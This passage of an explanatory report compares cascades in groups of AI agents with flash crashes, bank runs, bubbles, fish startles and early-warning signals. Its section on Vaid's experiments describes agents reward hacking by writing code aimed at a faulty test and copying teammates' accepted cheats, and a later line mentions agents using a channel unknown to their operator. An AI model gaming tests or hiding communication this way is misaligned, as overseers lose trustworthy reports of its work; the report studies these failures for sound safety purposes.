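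Even an exact branching ratio would reveal little about crashes. In the version that Filimonov and Sornette used, a tiny rise counts as much as a large fall, so a ratio of 0.7 could describe a busy market with no overall change in price. They also note that traders split large orders into many small ones. The mutual fund company's sale would look like thousands of events that triggered one another, although they all came from one decision.

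### Price, debt and the power to stop

Market crashes are a poor guide to flocks or to most networks of agents, partly because traders share a common price. A fall in the E-mini reaches every trading program almost at once, while a starling's turn has to pass from bird to bird. Markets also reward buyers for countering a fall, because the further a price drops below what something is worth, the more a buyer can gain. That reward failed to stop the falls for a few minutes in 2010 and for a few days in 2007, and then it worked. The agents in the opinion experiments had no comparable reward for disagreeing.

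Trading also differs from the spread of messages because nobody can copy a contract. When one fast trader sold to another in May 2010, the group's total holdings stayed the same, so the group could trade over 27,000 contracts and add only about 200 to its holdings. An agent that passes on a false message still has it, so the number of agents with it can grow at every step.

Debt forces funds to act even when they expect prices to recover. Language agents usually have no equivalent constraint, but a fixed rule can have the same effect, as the shared risk rules did in Kohli's simulated market. For example, an agent that must shut down a service after three error reports cannot wait, just as a fund cannot wait when its lender demands repayment.

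Trading halts may be the most useful feature to copy. An exchange can stop everyone at once because every trade on it passes through its computers, and can let participants revise their orders before trading restarts. A group of agents could have a similar state, in which they can still read, write and correct each other but can't carry out any action. This would be fairly simple inside one company but much harder across several, where no single operator handles all the messages and stopping only some of the agents could cut the rest off from help, as the separate pauses did to the stock market. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades that evening, but deleted files and sent emails can rarely be reversed.

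The official findings on the 2010 flash crash concern conventional trading programs, so they can't show whether language agents would make such crashes more likely. In a June 2026 speech, Breeden treated herding by AI agents as a danger to prepare for, and Ross and colleagues tested language-model traders only in a simulated market.

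## How strongly do AI agents copy one another?

Trading programs can trigger each other's trades through a shared price without imitating anyone, but a mistake usually spreads through a group of language agents only if they copy what they see other agents do. The amount of copying varied widely between experiments. In some, nearly every agent copied a single teammate, while in others, agents ignored their peers even when following them would have helped.

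### Seventeen experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports the strongest copying. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in writing beforehand. Vaid reports 20,111 agents from six models but counts an agent again for every round it played, so there were closer to 12,000 separate agents.

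The study examined reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer for that test.

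Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared record, a file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

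A problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too, so this comparison does not prove copying. Vaid addressed this in later experiments by planting a real agent's cheat in the record and changing one detail at a time.

The jump from 7% to 94% also combines the effect of the team instructions with the effect of seeing accepted cheats in the record. The instructions said that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents (44%) to cheat, with nothing in the record to copy. It also explains why a third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first one raised cheating from 44% to 96%. This increase of 52 percentage points is still very large, but it is smaller than the 87-point jump that includes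 both effects.

### Permission or method

The table gives the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna under different conditions. The experiments did not all use the same problems, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
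| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had read it and nearly always rejected it | 34% |

Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as permission. In their written reasoning, agents often cited acceptance as their reason for copying ("past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable"). Written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence.

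But the record also shows agents how to cheat. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed a dishonest one that did. This probably explains why a third of agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Even an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the cheating rate among single agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Rejecting bad work is therefore only a partial fix if other agents can still read it.

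Warnings worked well if they came before a cheat was accepted. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, one honest agent's warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. In a team with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The fitted opinion rules are based on how many peers take each side, so they would not predict such a large effect from one or two messages.

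The warning's position also mattered. An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then.

The cheating habit lasted as long as the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems that had an empty record, compared with 32% for agents whose earlier record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, it cheated on 39%, not much above 32%.

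Models differed widely in how much they copied. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, so this result may not generalize to the others. In work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

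### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating would spread. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round, 64 planted agents that always submitted correct code, and 191 live agents. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, while in random networks they seldom were.

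On one problem, with the honest planted agents silent, 11% of the live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later 30% did, so the share grew by a factor of about 1.4 per round on average. This factor counts agents that cheated again and agents that cheated without copying anyone, so it is not a branching ratio. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

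The planted cheater can explain only a small part of the cheating in the first round. In a network of 191 live agents, 11% is 21 agents, but only six agents could see the planted cheat. Even if all six were live and copied it, 15 others cheated without having seen a cheat. Those 15 are about 8% of the agents with no cheating neighbour, so the 2% is probably an average that includes networks with much less cheating.

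Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can lead agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, although none of those teammates had cheated. When the record was empty, almost none cheated, even in teams of 256. In the first round of the network experiment, nearly every agent saw only honest neighbours whose code could not pass, so the same cause may apply there.

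Copying from the planted cheater can't account for all the cheating in later rounds either. Cheating can spread only one link per round. In a clustered network, 60 agents lie within four links of the planted cheater, and about 45 of them would be live if the honest planted agents were evenly spread. Even if all 45 had copied the cheating, only 24% of the live agents would have been cheating, but the clustered networks reached 26%. Most of the spread probably began with the agents that cheated on their own in the first round. Every network contained a planted cheater, so the experiment can't show how much cheating would have developed without one.

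The growth would also have had to slow down, because at 1.4 times per round the share of cheaters would go from 30% to more than 100% within four rounds. If the cheaters were scattered at random, about 79% of agents already had at least one cheating neighbour when the share was 30%. If 44% of exposed agents cheat, the share would reach about 35% in the next round and level off a little below 40%. It could go higher if agents with several cheating neighbours are more likely to cheat than agents with one, as the team experiments suggest.

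The 12 networks provide less evidence than they might seem to. Judging by the agent counts, the rise from 11% to 30% comes from only four of them, all working on the same problem. On another problem, a planted agent also cheated, but no other agent did in 3,055 submissions. On the first problem, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds.

All the networks were the same size, so the effect of size wasn't tested. In a clustered network of 25,600 agents, a planted cheat could still reach only 60 others in four rounds, or 0.2% of the total. More agents would cheat on their own in a larger network, and the final share of cheaters might hardly change. That would look like the size-independent response expected near a critical point but have a different cause. Testing for that response would require networks of several sizes, some without a planted cheater, and enough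 rounds for a cheat to spread across them.

### When it makes sense to follow others

Copying can also be a sensible way to use information. In what economists call an information cascade, people ignore what they privately know because the evidence from other people's choices outweighs it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

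Suppose people choose in turn between A and B, one of which is better. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and each can see earlier choices but not earlier hints. The first two people choose A. The third has a hint for B, but with two hints for A and one for B, A is still 70% likely to be better, so the third person also chooses A. The fourth person knows that the third choice revealed nothing, and so is in the same position. From then on everyone chooses A, whatever their hints.

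Everyone in this queue reasons correctly, but the group can still be wrong. If people follow their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced, there is a 49% chance that the first two hints are both right and start a correct cascade, and a 9% chance that both are wrong and start a mistaken one. Otherwise the two hints cancel out, and the next two people are in the same situation. About 16% of cascades are therefore wrong (9 out of 58), however many people join. If a hundred people voted on their hints instead, the majority would almost never be wrong.

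The resulting agreement is also fragile, because even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the two hints that started the cascade. In the opinion experiments, by contrast, each additional supporter increased the majority's influence.

A market price can prevent such cascades. If the price rises after each purchase to fully reflect what the purchase reveals about the asset's value, a trader with an unfavorable hint will find the asset too expensive and sell. Herding, or following earlier traders against one's own hint, is profitable only if the price adjusts too slowly.

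### Traders that trusted their own information

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested copying in four language models. They used an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and its price started at 50. Eight traders took turns, each with one chance to trade and a hint about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time. In every round, each trader said what it would do if the hint pointed to 100 and what it would do if the hint pointed to 0.

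| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully: buys on a good hint, sells on a bad one | 46% | 61% |
| Price adjusts fully: makes the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
| Price adjusts slowly: buys on a good hint, sells on a bad one | 51% | 97% |
| Price adjusts slowly: makes the same trade whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, the models did not trade on one or both hints. When they did ignore their hints, they always traded against the trend.

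The professionals did not herd much either. In a redraft of the same paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimate by simulation that the professionals followed the crowd against their own hint in only about 5% of decisions when the price adjusted fully and 6% when it adjusted slowly. Their other identical trades went against the trend or happened when there was no trend to follow. Most of the gap between people and models therefore has little to do with herding.

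The models' independence was partly a mistake. With a slowly adjusting price, herding would have been more profitable in about 37% of their decisions, but they never herded. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one, which would be correct if it had seen no trades. Given the trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was better with either hint. The model expected to gain about 32 by selling on a bad hint, but it would have lost 21 on average.

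A model that read the trading history correctly would herd more in this market. The four models are well behind current ones, so their limited herding may not predict how newer models would behave.

Hansen and Lee got the models to herd by telling them when herding was the best choice. When the price adjusted slowly, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15. But the prompt included an explicit instruction to "follow the herd", so these results partly measure obedience. Even with that instruction, Amazon's Nova Pro never herded, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 did so 75% of the time.

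Changing the colours of the hints also changed the agents' decisions. The original hints were white for good and blue for bad. When red meant good and green meant bad, Llama 3 sometimes herded, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards. Agents that share a model can therefore fail together without copying one another, as a market full of Claude 3.5 Sonnet traders would have done here.

### Leaving a fund before the others do

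A run on an investment fund needs no copying, only a belief about what others will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to decide at the same moment whether to take their money out. Anyone who left received 1. The payoff for staying was

2θ · (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number who leave. The factor 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them.

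At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if everyone else stays and 0.79 if the other 29 all leave. Staying and leaving are equally good if exactly 20 others leave. Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above roughly 0.77. In between, the right choice depends on how many other investors leave.

The study compared two kinds of AI investor. Q-learning programs know nothing at the start and learn by trial and error, keeping a score for each action and updating it after every round:

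new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff

After 500,000 rounds, the Q-learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. They never saw one another's choices, but they influenced each other through their payoffs.

Their coordination became harmful when the fund could default. Staying now paid nothing with probability 1 − θ, and paid more the rest of the time to keep the average the same. The Q-learners began to leave even when staying was clearly better. At θ = 0.8, for example, the score for staying should be about 1.6 if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row would reduce it to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 for leaving. Such a run has a probability of only 0.03%, but it is almost bound to happen over many thousands of rounds. The program then stays only in occasional random trials, which become rarer over time, so it seldom gets the payoffs that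 would correct its score. Each investor that leaves also lowers the payoff for those that remain.

The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons before it answers. The possibility of default hardly affected them, because they calculated average payoffs correctly. In the middle range of θ, though, copies given the same prompt made different choices. Some stayed because they expected the others to stay, while others left because they expected the worst outcome.

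When the researchers gave each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true value, the copies stopped disagreeing about strategy. Each assumed that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, and adopted the same kind of rule. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left, but only because their estimates differed. Anand and colleagues therefore found language models acting consistently without copying one another. A bad report that lowered all the estimates at once could make them leave together.

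### Bubbles with little sign of herding

Prices give agents another way to react to each other. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (April 2026), Ouyang and Sui built markets of 20 language agents that traded a share over 20 rounds. The instructions stated that the share was always worth 14, and the market bought back every share at that price at the end. Agents saw past prices and trading volumes but not each other's orders.

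Some models produced large bubbles and others none. Prices were typically off by about 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 with GPT-4o mini, but by only 0.03 with DeepSeek V3. With the later Llama 3.3 70B they were off by about 0.2, so a routine upgrade within one model family could turn a market with severe bubbles into one with practically none. Mixing two models often gave an error between those of the two on their own, but in some mixtures the bubble-prone agents pushed the price up almost as far as they would have alone.

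On average, agents expected recent price rises to continue, and those that expected higher prices bought more. This creates a feedback loop without any agent deciding to imitate another. Ouyang and Sui had a language model score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for different kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for chasing trends was 0.18 higher than at other times, the score for knowingly joining a bubble in order to sell later was about 0.21 higher, and the score for herding was at most 0.014 higher.

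When the researchers then changed the instructions to encourage trend-chasing, the average price rose from about 17 to 22, but encouraging herding left it at 17. The agents could not see what individual peers were doing, so they had little to act on when told to follow their peers. Agents in such a market may therefore have a low herding score and still be following the crowd by following the price.

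### Why the results differ

How much an agent copies seems to depend first on what it can gain from another's action. In Vaid's experiments, a teammate's code was a complete solution to a problem that could not be solved honestly. In Hansen and Lee's market, a trade was only weak evidence about a price, and each trader already had an equally good hint of its own. In the opinion experiments, agents had no private evidence, and many followed the majority.

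How agents use the same information can depend on the task. Hansen and Lee's agents gave too little weight to past trades, while Ouyang and Sui's gave too much to past prices. In Hansen and Lee's market, each agent traded once and profited based on the asset's final value, so guessing what others would pay next was useless. In Ouyang and Sui's bubble markets, agents could resell at any time, so a buyer who expected the price to keep rising could hope to profit by reselling.

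Agents probably also copy more when they can see who has succeeded. Vaid's agents could see which work had passed, while the traders learned nothing about anyone's profits until the end. Showing traders which peers had made money might increase copying, though none of these studies tried it.

The choice of model could explain much of the rest of the difference. Vaid's agents ran mostly on gpt-5.6-luna, and Hansen and Lee's ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. The two studies had no models in common, so the effects of task and model are hard to separate. Running the trading experiment with gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 would be a cheap way to test whether a model that copies code also copies trades.

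An engineer can roughly estimate a branching ratio from copying rates like Vaid's by multiplying the number of agents that read each piece of work by the increase in cheating that one accepted cheat causes. With six readers, the ratio would be about 3.1 for gpt-5.6-luna, 4.6 for gpt-4.1, 2.5 for gpt-5.6-terra and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures apply only to the start of a cascade, before readers have seen several cheats, and only to problems like the ones Vaid used.

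The ratio for gpt-5.6-luna would fall below 1 only if more than two thirds of the readers in a mixed group were agents that never copy. Giving each piece of work one reader instead of six would lower the ratio to about 0.5 without changing any model, but it would leave fewer agents to notice a faulty test and warn the others.

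## Can a cascade be forecast before it starts?

A cascade forecast could predict any of three things: which conditions make a group fragile, how far a particular disturbance would spread, or when a failure will happen. An avalanche service can mark a slope as dangerous and estimate how far a slide would run without knowing when the snow will give way. Similarly, the tipping points that De Marzo and colleagues calculated show which conditions are fragile but not when a failure will happen.

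### Slow recovery as a warning

In the ecologists' picture of a ball in a hollow, the hollow gets shallower as a tipping point approaches, so the ball rolls back more slowly after each nudge. Researchers call this critical slowing down, although it happens near tipping points as well as critical points. Close to the bottom of the hollow, the ball's distance x from its resting place follows

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

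where λ is the recovery rate, dW is a small random nudge and σ is the strength of the nudges. An observer who can't see the hollow can still measure two things that depend on λ:

variance = σ²/(2λ)

lag-one autocorrelation = e^(−λ)

Lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between each observation and the next, here one unit of time later. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. A disturbance then takes about 7 time units to halve, up from 0.7.

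Scheffer and co-workers made the case for such signals in a 2009 *Nature* review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, but left open whether highly complex real systems would show them.

The opinion model with 50 ordinary agents, a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.1 shows how late the warning can come. The group tips when the fifteenth stubborn dissenter arrives. In the table, each ordinary agent answers once per time unit on average.

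| Stubborn dissenters | Recovery rate λ | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

An autocorrelation estimate from 100 observations is typically off by almost 0.1, so the rise from 0.41 to 0.56 would be hard to notice. The rise to 0.88 would be obvious, but by then one more dissenter is enough to tip the group, and random replies may tip it sooner.

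*Human Values Matter* (2026) applied the idea to simulated communities of language agents with different values. The lag-one autocorrelation was 0.985 under one set of values and 0.958 under another, which the paper interprets as a difference in how close the communities were to a tipping point. By the formula above, a disturbance would take about 66 rounds to shrink to 37% of its size in the first community and 23 in the second. This is a tentative forecast of which conditions are fragile, because a slow change in outside conditions can also raise autocorrelation, much as it can inflate a market's branching ratio.

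### Crashes that arrive without an approach

Slow recovery can warn of a tipping point only if the group approaches it gradually. A sudden shock can tip a group that was still recovering quickly from small disturbances. A cause shared by many agents may give even less notice. If a supplier installs a faulty model at midnight, nothing in the agents' behaviour at 11 p.m. can reveal it.

Cryptocurrency markets have had both gradual and sudden crashes. Many traders buy with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically sell a trader's holdings once losses pass a limit. Those sales lower the price and push other traders past their limits. On 10 October 2025, such a cascade closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours.

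Garcia Seuma (2026) looked for slowing down before seven cascades in Bitcoin futures in *Where does the criticality live?*, using 39 combinations of statistical settings for each. The autocorrelation of the price rose significantly before five of the cascades under 67% to 85% of the combinations. The other two cascades followed unexpected news about tariffs, and autocorrelation rose significantly before them under only 3% and 10% of the combinations. The theory predicts this difference, but Garcia Seuma noticed the pattern in these seven events and says it needs testing on new ones.

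No measure of slowing down worked for all seven events. In October 2025 the signal appeared in the amount of borrowing and the flow of orders but not in the price, while in August 2024 it was mainly in the price. Anyone who studied only the October crash would have chosen the wrong variables to watch for the August one.

The balance between aggressive buying and aggressive selling became less variable before all six cascades with data. Garcia Seuma compared these declines in variability with 300 ordinary periods and found that the six together were very unlikely to be due to chance. But two of the declines were well within the ordinary range, so a trader could not have relied on them as a warning.

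### A century of share prices

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) studied three US and two European stock indices in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*. They found that variance rose before the major crashes they examined, including those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but they found no critical slowing down before any of them.

This can happen because, in the formulas for x, doubling the strength of the random disturbances quadruples the variance but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Guttal and colleagues therefore think that growing disturbances pushed the markets out of a state that was still stable, which is the tipping by noise that ecologists describe.

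They then searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index for periods when variability had risen almost without interruption for about a year, and found 16. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were false alarms. The warnings came between three months and five years ahead. An investor who sold at the start of the longest warning, in December 1995, would have missed more than four years of rising prices.

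Counting a signal that appears five years before a crash as a success is generous. Guttal and colleagues say that the signals can't predict when a crash will occur. The signals show that the market has become more disturbed, which is closer to a forecast of fragile conditions than of a crash.

*Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* reports a more promising result. It mapped how European share indices influenced one another and found that tight clusters of influence switched rapidly on and off before market shifts. The researchers first noticed this pattern in charts of past shifts, so it needs to be tested on later ones. Negative results also appear outside finance, as in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), which studied the collapse of honey bee colonies.

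### Looking only at the groups that failed

Studying past collapses creates a bias of its own. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that usually recovers from losses but dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so the population never approached a tipping point, but it still collapsed by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs.

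The researchers then examined the period just before each collapse, as someone with historical records would. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these periods than in the runs as a whole. To die out by chance, a population must suffer several bad steps in a row, each starting from where the last one ended. Such a streak looks like slow recovery, even though the population's tendency to return to normal has not weakened.

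The title refers to a mistake in criminal trials. In a 1968 California case, the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. But a large population may contain several people who match, so the chance that a matching defendant is innocent can be much higher. Similarly, finding that most collapses followed a signal doesn't show that most signals precede a collapse. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large deviation can produce the same false signal, even if the system then returns to normal.

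An archive of AI incidents would have this selection bias, since it would contain only groups that failed. A company can avoid the bias by running the same group of agents many times and analysing every run, which ecologists can rarely do with a lake.

### The dispute over VPIN

After the 2010 flash crash, three researchers proposed an alarm that monitors orders instead of prices. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, called it VPIN, for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". It divides trading into n successive batches of equal volume V and measures how one-sided they are:

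VPIN = (1/n) Σ |V_buy − V_sell| / V

V_buy is the volume in trades that buyers started, and V_sell is the volume in trades that sellers started. If every batch is 60% buying, VPIN is 0.2. One-sided trading suggests that some traders know something the others don't. Market makers who keep taking the other side lose money, and they may leave the market just when other traders need them. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), by the same researchers, described VPIN as a useful indicator of short-term volatility.

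They reported that VPIN had reached its highest level in E-mini history by 2:30 p.m. on the day of the crash, two minutes before the mutual fund company began its sale. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found instead that VPIN peaked after the crash. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they calculated that it was high but not extraordinary when the crash began. The original version of VPIN had been higher on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of their sample, and a later version had been higher on 49.

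Part of the disagreement is about what counts as extreme. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so readings in the top 1% occur on well over 1% of days. In Andersen and Bondarenko's data, the later version of VPIN reached its top 1% on about eight days a year and its top 10% on 16% of days. Easley and colleagues had suggested temporarily halting trading at the 10% level.

VPIN is also circular, because its inventors estimated how much of the trading was buying or selling from price changes. Large price changes tend to follow other large price changes, so a measure built from them will predict volatility even if it contains no information about who is trading. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN added no predictive power once they controlled for current volume and volatility. Half an hour before the crash, a simple comparison of the VIX, an index of expected volatility, with its average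 over the past month was already near its top 1%, while the later version of VPIN was only around its 80th percentile.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A rejoinder* (2014), Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported VPIN. Some of the argument was about which of several versions of the measure to test. But an alarm is worth adopting only if it does better than simpler ones, and Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger evidence on whether VPIN does.

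### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better alarm would be unreliable if cascades were rare. Suppose a group of agents has one serious cascade in 1,000 days, and an alarm detects 90% of cascades but also goes off on 5% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, it would give an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so under 2% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

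An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having if the response is cheap. If stopping the agents for an hour costs $10,000, stopping them at every alarm pays off on average only if it prevents more than about $565,000 of damage in a real cascade. Having a person check a few messages may cost only $50, in which case it needs to prevent about $2,800 of damage.

Adding a second alarm of the same quality helps if the two make independent mistakes. Both would then go off on 0.25% of normal days and 81% of cascade days, so about a quarter of joint alarms would be real. But two alarms that respond to the same data will often be wrong together, as VPIN and ordinary volatility probably would be.

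Knowing which conditions make agents prone to cascades helps more. If tests show that cascades happen on one day in 20 when all the agents rely on a single incident log, almost half of the same alarm's warnings on those days would be correct. An operator could ignore the alarm on other days.

### How far a startle will spread

Forecasting the size of a cascade is easier, at least in fish. Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups allows prediction*, filmed schools of about 150 golden shiners and analysed 138 spontaneous startles. They looked at which fish responded first to each one, and estimated the probability that a fish reacts when a particular neighbour startles:

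P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.302 − 1.421·L − 0.126·R))

L is the logarithm of the distance between the two fish. R is the startled fish's rank by apparent size among the neighbours in view, where 1 is the largest. Each step down in rank reduces the odds of a reaction by about 12%.

The researchers used these probabilities to build a network for the moment before each startle, with a link of known strength from every fish to every other. Cascades were larger on average when the neighbours of the fish that startled first also had strong links to each other. How fast that fish moved or turned made no difference, and fish at the centre of the network were not especially influential.

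In an epidemic, tight clusters usually slow the spread, because an infected person's contacts mostly meet people who have already been exposed. Startles spread differently in a school of fish, because each fish responds to the share of its visible neighbours that have startled, and in a tight cluster it soon sees several startled neighbours. Fish near the front and sides of the school had the most influence, partly because the fish around them could see fewer calm neighbours.

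To make a similar forecast for language agents, an operator would first need to know how the agents copy one another. A claim that agents adopt only after several peers support it should spread best from a tight cluster, but a malicious image that spreads after a single exposure should do better starting from an agent whose contacts aren't linked to each other. The most dangerous agents in the same network could therefore differ depending on what is spreading.

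Rosenthal and colleagues predicted average cascade sizes, but individual cascades varied. Their method also does not predict when a cascade will start. Each fish startled about once every 3.3 hours, or about one startle every 80 seconds in a school of 150, and the network does not show which fish will startle next.

### The same group, run four times

With language agents, researchers can directly measure how much the outcome depends on chance by restarting a group from the same setup. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same profiles, links and question, so that only the random sampling of the models' replies differed. They sorted the results into five types. A group that began with a clear majority could keep it, lose it or switch sides, and a group that began without one could stay split or form a majority.

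The researchers then used each run to predict the type of the other three. These predictions were frequently wrong because runs of the same group ended in different types, which would not happen if chance played no part.

Variation between runs of the same setup limits how accurate a forecast based on the setup alone can be. Suppose a group has a 70% chance of keeping its majority and a 30% chance of switching sides. Two runs will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly could still predict a single run correctly only 70% of the time. If two runs match with probability a, no forecast based on the setup alone can be right with probability greater than √a. A forecaster who waits for the agents' first answers may do better, since those answers also vary between runs.

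Forecasts for many groups can be much more accurate than forecasts for one. For two of the models, the initial majority weakened or flipped in as many as 11% to 12% of groups. A company with 1,000 similar groups could plan for over a hundred such changes without knowing which groups would change. This works only if the groups change largely independently, and a shared model or news source could make many of them change at once.

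### A test with harmless mistakes

An operator can test how a group responds before a real failure happens. El and colleagues suggest deliberately changing links, messages or starting opinions to see whether their fitted rule predicts the result. In a simple version, the operator would plant a harmless mistake, such as a wrong meeting-room number, in a test copy of a working system.

The groups could have 32, 128 and 512 agents. In each group, the operator would plant the mistake in no agents, one agent, a tenth of them or a quarter of them, and run each case with links on and with links off. The runs with no planted mistake matter because some agents will get the room wrong on their own. With links off, agents would read messages recorded in runs with no planted mistake instead of live messages.

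Three measurements would be enough to start with:

- spread, meaning how many more agents have the wrong number than in the runs where nobody planted it;
- recovery time, meaning how long that excess takes to shrink to 37% of its peak;
- the correlation between agents' errors on their ordinary tasks.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One planted mistake misleads about the same number of agents in every group | The group is well below a critical point |
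| One planted mistake misleads about the same share of every group, and larger groups take longer to recover | The group is near a critical point |
| The mistake fades when a tenth of agents start with it but takes over when a quarter do | The group is in the ordered regime, with a tipping point in between |
| Errors on ordinary tasks are as strongly correlated with links off as with links on | The errors have a common cause |

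A shared record can make a group of agents look near-critical when it isn't. Recovery time helps to rule this out, because large groups that read one record should recover as fast as small ones. The mistake should not spread when the links between agents are off. If it does, the agents have a channel that the operator doesn't know about, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Sixty runs of each of the 24 combinations would involve about 320,000 agents in total, roughly as many as El and colleagues simulated. Sixty runs per combination is enough to find common outcomes but not rare ones. If a group never tips in 60 runs, its true chance of tipping could still be almost 5% per run. Ruling out a chance of one in 1,000 with similar confidence would take about 3,000 runs.

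A smaller version could run every week and after each change of model or prompt. If the group took longer and longer to recover from the same planted mistake, it would be losing resilience. Slower recovery is stronger evidence than rising autocorrelation in ordinary records, because the operator knows exactly when the disturbance began and how large it was. The planted mistake should resemble the failures the operator fears, because agents that quickly correct a wrong room number might still copy a teammate's method of passing an impossible test.
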